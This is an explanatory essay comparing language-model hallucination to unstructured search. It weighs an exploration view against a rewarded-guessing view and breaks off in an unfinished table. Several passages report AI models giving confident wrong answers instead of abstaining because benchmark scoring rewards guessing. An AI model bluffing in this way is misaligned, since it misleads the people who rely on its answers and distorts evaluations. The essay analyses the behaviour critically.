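# Language model hallucination as unstructured search: where the analogy holds and where it misleads

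## What hallucination and unstructured search mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models sometimes produce statements that sound plausible but are false, or that nothing in the user's request or the training data supports. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and most treat them as a defect to remove. Hallucination can also be seen as a search in which the model proposes candidates and a test separates the few that succeed from the many that fail. This comparison has no founding text and draws on separate claims by different writers about exploration, creativity and selection. How well it holds depends a good deal on what "hallucination" and "search" mean.

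### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

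In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network's scores for the next word are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one word at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

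Temperature divides every score before the softmax step. For a token with score z and temperature τ, the probability is exp(z/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, so the output hardly varies. At 10, the four probabilities range from 0.23 to 0.27, and at 100 they are practically equal. Temperature never changes the ranking, so raising it can bring the lowest-scoring word at most to an equal share.

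The scores come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where people have usually marked the better one. Krishnamurthy also describes training in which a program, such as a unit test for code, scores each answer. The weights stay fixed after training, though a prompt changes what the network computes.

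Nothing in the sampling loop checks whether a statement is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Support and truth

The birthday answers are hallucinations under any definition, but many outputs are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They note that their results also cover a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. This is because they assume error-free training data, and a false statement cannot be grounded in data that are all true. Real training data contain errors, and a model that repeats one is hallucinating under the first definition but not the second.

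Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separate three questions that people often run together:

- Does the output agree with the prompt? If it doesn't, they call it an intrinsic hallucination.
- Does it agree with the training data? If it doesn't, they call it an extrinsic hallucination.
- Is it true? They call this factuality, and don't count a failure of it as hallucination at all.

Part of their reason is that judging truth requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, whereas the prompt and the training data are at least definite bodies of text. The remedies also differ. Abstaining from an answer, for example by saying "I don't know", prevents hallucinations but gives the model no new knowledge.

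Other researchers define these terms differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses "extrinsic" for anything a summary adds to its source document, regardless of what the training data contain. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures, so a hallucination rate means little without knowing which definition the study used. The broad definition is the useful one for a comparison with search, because a search turns up both wrong candidates and unproven ones.

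Even support is not a single thing. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has the example of a prompt that gives Google's founding year as 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is true, the training data very likely contain it, and it contradicts the prompt. If an output counts as supported when either the prompt or the training data establish it, and as unsupported when neither does, support and truth give four combinations:

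| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Charles Darwin", when the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species* | "Tokyo" as host of the latest Summer Olympics, from a model whose training data end in September 2023, after the 2024 Games in Paris |
| **Unsupported** | A random guess at a stranger's birthday that happens to be right | A description of the books at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist |

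The Olympics and bookshop examples come from Bang and colleagues, who count only the bookshop example as a hallucination. Both would count as errors in a study of factual accuracy.

The exploration view depends on the unsupported but true cell, which contains several kinds of statements. Some are lucky guesses, which give no reason to expect the next guess to be any better. Others are discoveries, true statements that nobody had established and that a proof or an experiment later supports. A lucky guess and a discovery can look identical on the page. Sound inferences belong in the cell only if "support" means that some text states the claim outright. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, don't count a statement as a hallucination if it follows from the document.

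Two older studies of news summaries suggest how often unsupported content is true, though they checked support only against the prompt. Maynez and colleagues had people annotate summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, meaning information added to what the article says, were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much more even split. They labelled 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 summaries, and of those missing from the article, 441 were factual and 421 were not.

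The studies used different summarizers and counted differently. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge the factuality of a whole summary, so one false detail could make a summary count as false even if it also added a true one. One of their example summaries correctly adds that a London mayoral election took place in 2016, but in the same sentence invents a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. We can learn little about discovery from either result. In Cao and colleagues' main example, the summary calls "Mr Juncker" the European Commission President, which the article didn't mention but was public knowledge. The model recalled this from its training data, and it counts as supported by the stricter test in the table.

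### Unstructured search

Unstructured search means looking for a target among candidates when testing one candidate gives no information about any other. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists* defines it in nearly these terms. Much of the writing on the problem comes from quantum computing, because a quantum algorithm by Lov Grover speeds up the search. In the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), the searcher has a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. The searcher can run the function on any string but can learn nothing from its inner workings, so an ordinary computer may have to try all N = 2ⁿ strings to be certain of success.

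Whether a search has structure depends on the question as well as the data. *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution* illustrates this with a phone book. Finding the number for a name is a structured search because the names are in alphabetical order, but finding the name for a number is unstructured and takes about N/2 tries on average in a book of N names. A binary search of sorted data takes roughly log₂ N steps, according to *Test-State Approach to the Quantum Search Problem* (2011). For a million names, the binary search takes about 20 steps and the unstructured search takes about half a million.

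Guessing a birthday is a simple example. N is 365 if we ignore leap years, and the searcher learns only whether each guess is right.

- *Uniform draws with replacement.* Every date is equally likely on every draw, and old misses can come up again. The average is N tries, or 365.
- *Uniform draws without replacement.* The searcher crosses off each miss. The target is equally likely to turn up at any position from 1 to N, so the average is (N + 1)/2, or 183.
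- *Draws from an uneven distribution.* The searcher gives the target probability q on every independent draw. The average is 1/q.

The last formula follows from an equation for T, the average number of tries. The searcher always makes one try, which fails with probability 1 − q and leaves the searcher back at the start, so T = 1 + (1 − q)T, which gives T = 1/q. For uniform draws with replacement, q = 1/N, so the average is N tries.

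Remembering every miss therefore saves a blind searcher only about half the tries. Better aim can save far more. A searcher that knows the birthday is in September, October or November, and guesses evenly among those 91 days, needs 91 tries on average with no memory at all. Bad aim can make the search longer than blind guessing would. If q, the chance that each guess is right, is one in a thousand, the search takes 1,000 tries on average, and if q is zero it never ends.

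The proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which a searcher produces each candidate, and temperature reshapes it. If the right word in Jurafsky and Martin's example were "that", which has the lowest score, drawing it would take on average about 12 draws at temperature 1, about 4 at temperature 10, and about 25 million at temperature 0.1. If the right word were "all", which has the highest score, it would take fewer draws at lower temperatures.

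This gives two measures of success, which can differ widely. The hit rate is the share of proposed candidates that are correct or useful. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong. Its hit rate is 50%, and its coverage stays at 50% however often it tries. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt has the same hit rate, but its expected coverage after ten independent attempts is 99.9%.

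When a question has many correct answers, validity means producing only correct answers, and breadth means producing a large share of all the correct answers. A model that produces only a narrow set of the correct answers shows mode collapse.

### The analogy, part by part

A search has five parts, and a language model matches some of them much better than others.

| Part of a search | Nearest thing in a language model | How good is the match? |
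|---|---|---|
| Candidate space | Every string of tokens that could follow the prompt | Partial: there is no short list of N candidates, and many strings express the same answer |
| Proposal distribution | The token probabilities, multiplied along the answer | Close |
| Test | Nothing in the sampling loop | No obvious match |
| Memory of misses | Earlier attempts, if they are in the prompt | Partial |
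| Stopping rule | The end-of-sequence token or the length limit | No obvious match: it ends a text, right or wrong |

The test is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a proof checker, a program run, an experiment or a human reader. Krishnamurthy's formal definition of hallucination shows that the test is not part of the model. In this definition, a verifier scores each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (fully supported), and hallucination is one minus that score. The verifier is a database, a retrieval system or a human fact-checker, all of which are outside the model. Post-training can use a test to reward good answers, but by the time a user prompts the model, only the test's effect on the proposal distribution remains.

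Whether a model can use its earlier attempts depends on how people run it. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play a game of combining elements to discover new ones. The prompt included the history of earlier trials, so the models could learn from their misses. Separate conversations with fixed weights have no such record. If a model answers "3 July" in one conversation, that date is just as likely in the next, as in drawing with replacement.

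A searcher and a model can also stop for different reasons. In *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, a searcher must report when a problem has no solution. The nearest equivalent for a model is to abstain, but a searcher can establish that there is no solution by trying every candidate, while a model may abstain before trying any. To abstain sensibly, a model therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that its stated or implied confidence matches how often its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

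A single answer is one draw from a proposal distribution. It becomes part of a search only when something draws again and checks the results. Even then, the search may be structured. A failed proof often shows where the difficulty lies, whereas a wrong guess at a birthday rules out only that date.

### Three positions and four questions

On the exploration view, hallucinations are trials, most of which fail, and only the few that pass a test are valuable. On the rewarded-guessing view, which Kalai and colleagues defend, models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On the patterned-failure view, hallucinations come from particular faults inside the model, so they recur in ways that random trials would not.

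Four questions divide these positions:

- When a model answers the same question many times, do its unsupported guesses vary, or does it repeat the same few?
- How well do models explore when exploring is the task?
- Is error the price of novelty, so that a model can gain validity only by giving up breadth?
- When a system of model and test finds something new, how much of the work does the test do?

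## The case for treating hallucination as exploration

The exploration view descends from a theory of human creativity that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". Campbell thought people reach new ideas by producing "thought trials" without knowing which will work, and then keeping the ones that do. In a passage quoted in *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, he called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

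One of Campbell's examples was Logic Theorist, an early computer program of Herbert Simon's that searched for proofs. It kept steps that made a proposition more similar to the desired result and dropped steps that made it less similar. This rule shrinks the search enormously, but it misses roundabout proofs that have to begin by moving away from the goal. Campbell argued that the rule is knowledge somebody already had, so it can't explain what is new in a solution. Beyond that knowledge, he wrote, "new discoveries must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives". The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) interprets this passage as saying that narrowing the space isn't blind, but searching what remains is.

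In that sense, a search can be blind even when it is limited to a promising range, like guessing a birthday that is known to fall in autumn. Training could narrow a language model's search in the same way. It rules out nearly all strings of tokens as implausible, and when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it has to guess among the rest.

### Why "blind" does not mean "random"

The psychologist Dean Simonton has been the theory's main defender since the 1980s, and for a long time he treated "blind" and "random" as the same thing. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls this a clearly unwarranted change to Campbell's theory. Campbell never required randomness, and he counted systematic search as a way of producing blind variations. For example, a person looking for a coin in a field can dig it up square by square in a fixed order without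 knowing which square holds the coin.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner found three different meanings of "blind" in this debate. As Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, sets them out:

- Variation is *random* if every candidate is equally likely.
- It is *undirected* if the factors that decide whether a candidate survives have no influence on whether it occurs. Genetic mutation is like this. Some mutations are much more common than others, but a cold climate doesn't make a mutation for thicker fur more likely.
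- It is *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether the candidate is any good.

Campbell was not consistent. In 1960 he wrote that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, and no more likely late in a series than early. This description is close to the definition of unstructured search, but Kronfeldner considers the description misleading because it suggests that all trials are equally likely. By 1974 Campbell was saying he had meant "unjustified".

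A language model's outputs are not random in the first sense, because training makes some continuations far more probable than others. It is less clear whether they are undirected. Kronfeldner distinguishes the influence of current selection from constraints left by past selection, and a model's fixed weights look like such constraints. But the outputs are still directed, because the prompt contains information about what the user is currently trying to do, which makes useful answers more likely. Critics of Campbell make the same objection about scientists, who come up with hypotheses for a particular problem and so tend to produce relevant ones.

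This leaves "unjustified", which does fit. But Kronfeldner points out that it covers every way of forming hypotheses except one guaranteed to succeed, so people who agree on all the facts can still argue about the word. If hallucination is blind variation only in this sense, we know that the output needs checking, but little about whether checking it is likely to turn up anything useful.

### Simonton's definition of creativity

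Simonton's later work makes the theory more exact. He describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes up at the start. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. He then defines creativity as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

A creative idea is therefore unlikely, useful and surprising. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has a creativity score of 0.405. Simonton also defines "sightedness", s = p × u × v, which reaches 1 when the first idea to come up is perfect and the person already knew it would be, as when a mathematician applies the quadratic formula. The lower v is, the blinder the idea. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both creativity and sightedness, so it is partly sighted and partly blind.

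When v is close to zero, the other two numbers can take any values. Simonton names four such cases, which the last column of this table extends to language models.

| Simonton's name | p | u | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem finding | High | Low | A baseless answer that the model gives readily and that is wrong |
| Lucky guess | High | High | A baseless answer that the model gives readily and that is right |
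| Mind wandering and tinkering | Low | Low | A rare output that is no use |
| Creativity | Low | High | A rare output that passes a test |

The best argument for tolerating hallucination comes from Simonton's account of mind wandering. Almost all the ideas it produces are useless, but because it generates them without regard to their value, it can't reject the good ones by mistake. Experts do reject ideas early, usually with good reason. No chemist today would explain a reaction with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released when things burned. A model that withheld every statement it lacked good evidence for would filter in the same way and lose any unlikely statement that happened to be true.

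The formula also limits the argument because it multiplies its three factors, so an idea with no use scores zero however rare or surprising it is. Raising a model's temperature makes improbable outputs more common without making them more useful.

Simonton admits that the claim that creative ideas are blind can look like a tautology, since it follows from including 1 − v in the definition of creativity. It therefore can't show that any particular generator is worth running. His most testable prediction was the "equal-odds rule", that the ratio of hits to attempts doesn't depend on how many attempts a person makes, so the way to have more successes is to produce more work. Several studies have since challenged the rule, and Simonton now thinks it was a distortion to apply Campbell's theory to finished works, when Campbell wrote about single thoughts. The corresponding claim for language models,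 that the hit rate doesn't fall as the number of samples grows, has to be measured.

### Altman's remark

The best-known statement of this view for language models came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the Dreamforce conference in September 2023. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, asked him about the hardest part of dealing with hallucinations. According to Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he answered that much of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". Altman said that people who want to look something up already have databases, and that the new systems are powerful because they can come up with new ideas. He said developers could make a model that never says anything it isn't 100% sure of, but it would lack "the magic that people like so much".

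Altman said that users want a system to be creative or factual as the occasion requires, and he didn't defend false answers to factual questions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) reports that he added that OpenAI was working on this. Benioff told the same conference that he calls hallucinations "lies". Later in the conversation, Altman said that intelligence involves the ability to hallucinate, to come up with novel ideas and to have "a feedback loop to test those". This is Campbell's theory in brief, with both variation and selection, but people who quote only Altman's first remark leave out the selection.

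Altman gave no measurements. His claim about certainty is plausible, because requiring 100% confidence would rule out most conjectures along with most errors. But that is an extreme setting, and we can't infer from it what a model would lose by declining to answer when it is only 20% sure, or by presenting the same idea as a guess.

### Sorting noise from discovery

*Position: Reframing Hallucination*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, goes much further. It argues that the usual tests of models, such as exact-match accuracy, penalize every departure from the training distribution and so suppress the exploration that discovery needs. It calls the result "epistemic mode collapse".

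Its explanation is geometric. A model represents text internally as points in a latent space with many dimensions. The paper supposes that established knowledge occupies a surface with fewer dimensions inside that space, and that valuable hallucinations are geodesics, or shortest paths, through the full space. On this account, they look like errors only when projected onto the surface. A rough analogy is the shortest flight path from London to Tokyo, which looks like a long detour on a flat map. The paper then divides non-factual outputs into Type I, which is noise that conflicts with the facts, and Type II, which is new but "structurally coherent" and which the paper treats as exploratory hypotheses.

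To reward Type II outputs, the paper proposes an exploratory signal-to-noise ratio, which balances an output's novelty against its structural plausibility. In its experiments, discovery needed "calibrated instability" in the model and peaked at a critical point, which the paper likens to a phase transition in physics. "Calibrated" here means tuned to the right amount and doesn't refer to confidence. If the result holds generally, extra randomness helps only up to a point.

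The proposal's weak point is that it infers value from coherence. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, which is why they mislead people. The description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist is coherent. A plausibility score could help decide which candidates to test first, and there may well be a signal for it to detect, since Yan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond Noise* that outputs nobody can yet verify are not uniformly noise. But the score can't replace the test, because a coherent falsehood and a coherent discovery may score the same.

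### Hallucinations as unlikely hypotheses

Boris Galitsky, a computer scientist at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, includes the test in his method. *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) treats a hallucination as a hypothesis with a low prior, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Abduction is reasoning from something you want to explain to a hypothesis that would explain it. Galitsky's version has a background theory T, a set A of possible hypotheses, a goal O, and a set of constraints such as physical laws and safety limits. An explanation is a selection H from A such that T and H together imply O, H breaks no constraint, and H is as simple or cheap as possible. It counts as an invention if it also differs from the standard designs.

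His main example is a chemical reactor. An engineer asked a model whether a reactor with a fixed bed of catalyst could regulate its temperature without external control. The model answered that it could, through an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism" in which hot spots move along the bed and even out the heat. Standard reactor theory has no such mechanism. The engineer treated the answer as a suggestion anyway and asked what else might damp the temperature swings. The analysis ruled out the mechanism the model had made up, but led to a design in which the catalyst's activity varies along the bed and highly conductive inserts carry heat away.

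Galitsky concludes that the hallucination widened the search, but his formal version of the example doesn't show this. The graded catalyst and the conductive inserts are already in the set A alongside the hallucinated mechanism, so a solver would find the same design without the hallucination. If the hallucination helped, it did so earlier, by prompting the engineer to think about passive control in a new way. The constraints also exclude any mechanism that accepted theory doesn't support. This is sensible engineering, but it means the test can find new combinations of known parts and would reject a hallucination that described a real but unknown mechanism.

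Galitsky also tried the method on 30 research questions, each designed to draw a plausible but wrong explanation out of a model. He measured how often a hallucinated answer led to a feasible and non-trivial invention:

| System | Share of hallucinations leading to an invention |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 6% |
| Model with constraint checking | 16% |
| Model with abduction | 30% |
| Full framework, which also generates rival explanations | 39% |

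The full framework does 2.4 times as well as constraint checking. Galitsky writes that it "nearly quadruples" the yield, but the paper's own figures don't support that. Evaluators rated the framework's inventions 4.0 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 3.4 for abduction alone. Galitsky acknowledges that 30 questions is a small sample and that the method relies on expert judgment. A larger problem is that every case began with a hallucination. There was no comparison group that began with correct answers, or with no model at all, so the results show that better reasoning gets more out of hallucinations, but not whether hallucinations are a good starting point.

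### Babble as a prompt for people

In the reactor story, the benefit came from the effect on the engineer. People on an online forum have built an argument around this effect. It starts from an objection to random idea generation, often called "babble". If a solution depends on n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and with n = 100, a machine checking a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The reply is that babble can help without containing the solution. Human thinking tends to continue in the direction it is already going, so from any starting point a person can reach only a narrow cone of ideas. Odd suggestions from a model widen the cone by letting the person change direction more sharply. The person who made this argument added that the human is still doing all the work, and that the argument might all be "overly abstract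 nonsense".

There is a little evidence that users feel such an effect. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples of surreal and metaphorical writing, such as a description of what a supernova tastes like. They had ten people use it for storytelling and mixed-reality tasks. Users described the experience as "unsettling in a generative way", and one compared it to being nudged sideways. The sessions were informal and did not measure whether the work improved. Users also could not mistake the output for fact, so it was closer to fiction than to hallucination in the usual sense.

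The cone argument requires less of the model than Campbell's theory does, because the outputs never have to be true. It also gives up most of the comparison with search, because the hallucination is no longer a candidate. In *The Eidos in the Echo*, Wang moves even further from search and proposes treating hallucinations as evidence of how a model organizes its concepts. On that approach, a false statement could be informative about the model, though not about the statement's subject.

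### Bown's reply

Oliver Bown, who studies computational creativity at the University of New South Wales, responded to Altman soon after the Dreamforce remark in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He accepts much of the exploration view and agrees with Simonton that creativity involves blind search, which he compares to a radar that sweeps every direction in order without knowing where anything is. But he objects that a search also needs a goal and some way of recognizing success. A language model by itself predicts plausible text. A user can describe a goal to it, but Bown argues that the model doesn't share the goal, and that even its critiques are further material for the user to judge.

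Bown therefore separates two kinds of creativity. "Adaptive" creativity combines generating with evaluating, and is what people usually mean by human intelligence. "Generative" creativity produces new things without a goal, as evolution does. Bown puts GPT in the generative category, but not as an insult. He thinks it is better than most generators because it handles context and combines constraints well, and that it can be very productive when a discerning person evaluates its output.

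But he denies that this justifies hallucination. People can imagine things without mistaking them for fact, so creativity doesn't require getting facts wrong. This seems right, and it is the strongest objection to Altman's version. The suggestion "Perhaps hot spots could migrate along the catalyst bed" gives an engineer everything the hallucinated answer did, without being false. An exploration view therefore has to defend producing unsupported candidates, but it doesn't have to defend asserting them.

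Failed trials can also do harm when the user doesn't know they are trials. Bown describes a supermarket app that made up recipes from the contents of a shopper's basket. The app recommended an "aromatic water mix" as a refreshing drink, but the recipe would have produced chlorine gas. A shopper looking for dinner ideas might not know to reject it, as a chemist would.

After seeing a version of GPT that wrote code, ran it on a server and chose its next step from the result, Bown conceded that the gap between such a system and full creative search might be "wearing" thin. This was a special mode of one product in 2023, but it is now an ordinary way to use a model. His objection is therefore much weaker for code, though it still applies to a model answering from its weights alone, and to goals that no program can check, including the aesthetic ones he cares about most. The change doesn't entirely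 favour the analogy with unstructured search, because an error message, like a failed proof, usually gives some clue about what to try next.

### What the view needs to be true

The exploration view makes several claims that evidence could support or undermine.

- **Unsupported outputs vary.** If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again explores nothing.
- **Enough of them are hits.** How many are enough depends on what a test costs. A thousand runs of a short program cost very little, while a thousand trial reactors would bankrupt anyone.
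- **The model proposes better candidates than chance would.** Otherwise the test is doing all the work, and a cheap random generator would serve as well.
- **The test rarely passes a wrong candidate.** Suppose one candidate in a thousand is right, and the test accepts every right one but also 1% of the wrong ones. About 11 candidates in a thousand will pass, and only one of those will be right.
- **Removing hallucinations would also remove discoveries.** This is what Altman's remark implies. It fails if a model can keep producing unusual ideas while marking them as guesses, or if training can reduce false statements without narrowing the range of true ones.

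The cone argument doesn't depend on most of these. It holds only if people do better work after reading a model's false statements than after reading its true ones or after seeing another odd stimulus, such as a random word.

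## The case for treating hallucination as rewarded guessing

On the rewarded-guessing view, a language model hallucinates for the same reason that a student bluffs in an exam: a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. The main source is the preprint by Kalai and his colleagues that contains the birthday example. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature*, which is that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if all its training text is true. Post-training could remove most of them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. This explanation doesn't assume that the guesses are useful.

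### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that has seen only true text would still produce falsehoods. They compare producing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid, and call the sorting task the Is-It-Valid problem. They show how to turn any language model into a sorter. If the sorter makes many mistakes because the training data contain no pattern to learn from, the model must also produce many false statements.

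The argument needs a few symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible but false ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid statements.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, so p̂(x) is the probability that it produces statement x.
- err is the model's error rate, the total probability that it gives to statements in E.

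The sorter faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from p, and the other half are false ones picked evenly from E. It looks up p̂(x) and calls a statement valid if that probability is greater than 1/|E|. The share of statements it gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the sorter accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if the total were too high or too low, scaling these probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions.

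The proof deals separately with the sorter's two kinds of mistake. When the sorter accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, while the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When the sorter rejects valid statements, calibration requires the model to give all the rejected statements together about as much probability as they have in the training text. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest must go to false statements.

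Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. There are 365 possible statements of it, one true and 364 false. If the model gives each a probability of 1/365, all of them fall below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. It classifies every false statement correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true statement makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The sorter accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

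A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, and the theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. It gives all its probability to a phrase that is much rarer in the training text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue in the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

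### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model must get birthdays wrong depends on how many are missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing ones directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the notebook only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The birthdays that appear once indicate how many others never appear, and aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

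The exact bound is a little weaker. In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and "I don't know" is also valid. If sr is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, N is the number of examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

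For birthdays, m is 364 and the second term is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 points, so a rate of 20% means a perfectly calibrated model must make at least about 18% errors. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The round figure is therefore right only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relationship.

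The bound also explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data. It doesn't explain the citations that models are known for making up, because books and papers are usually mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network represents facts such as titles less well than a database does.

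In another example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 finds by spelling out the word. No fact was missing from the training data in this case, so the part of the account about missing facts doesn't explain every hallucination.

### Why the guesses survive post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the most widely used tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. With this scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

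"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

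| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors. When GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues say that test scores affect models' behaviour because developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on scores. Developers are therefore less likely to keep a method that reduces hallucination but also lowers accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring systems to see whether its guessing changed. Their evidence shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

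### When a guess is worth making

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. If the model's probability of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − k(1 − c).

This is greater than zero when c(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only if

c > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if confidence is above |
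|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, so always answer |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it is worth making only if k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below 1/364. Even a very small penalty should stop such guesses.

The right penalty depends on how much an error harms the person who relies on the answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up how many people an elevator can carry. No single value of k suits every question, and a model that doesn't know the penalty can't work out when to abstain.

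### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". A question might come with a note that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. Under either rule, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident. They want to add such notes to existing benchmarks because developers give much less attention to separate hallucination tests.

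They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple way of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table compares each model with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
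|---|---|---|---|---|
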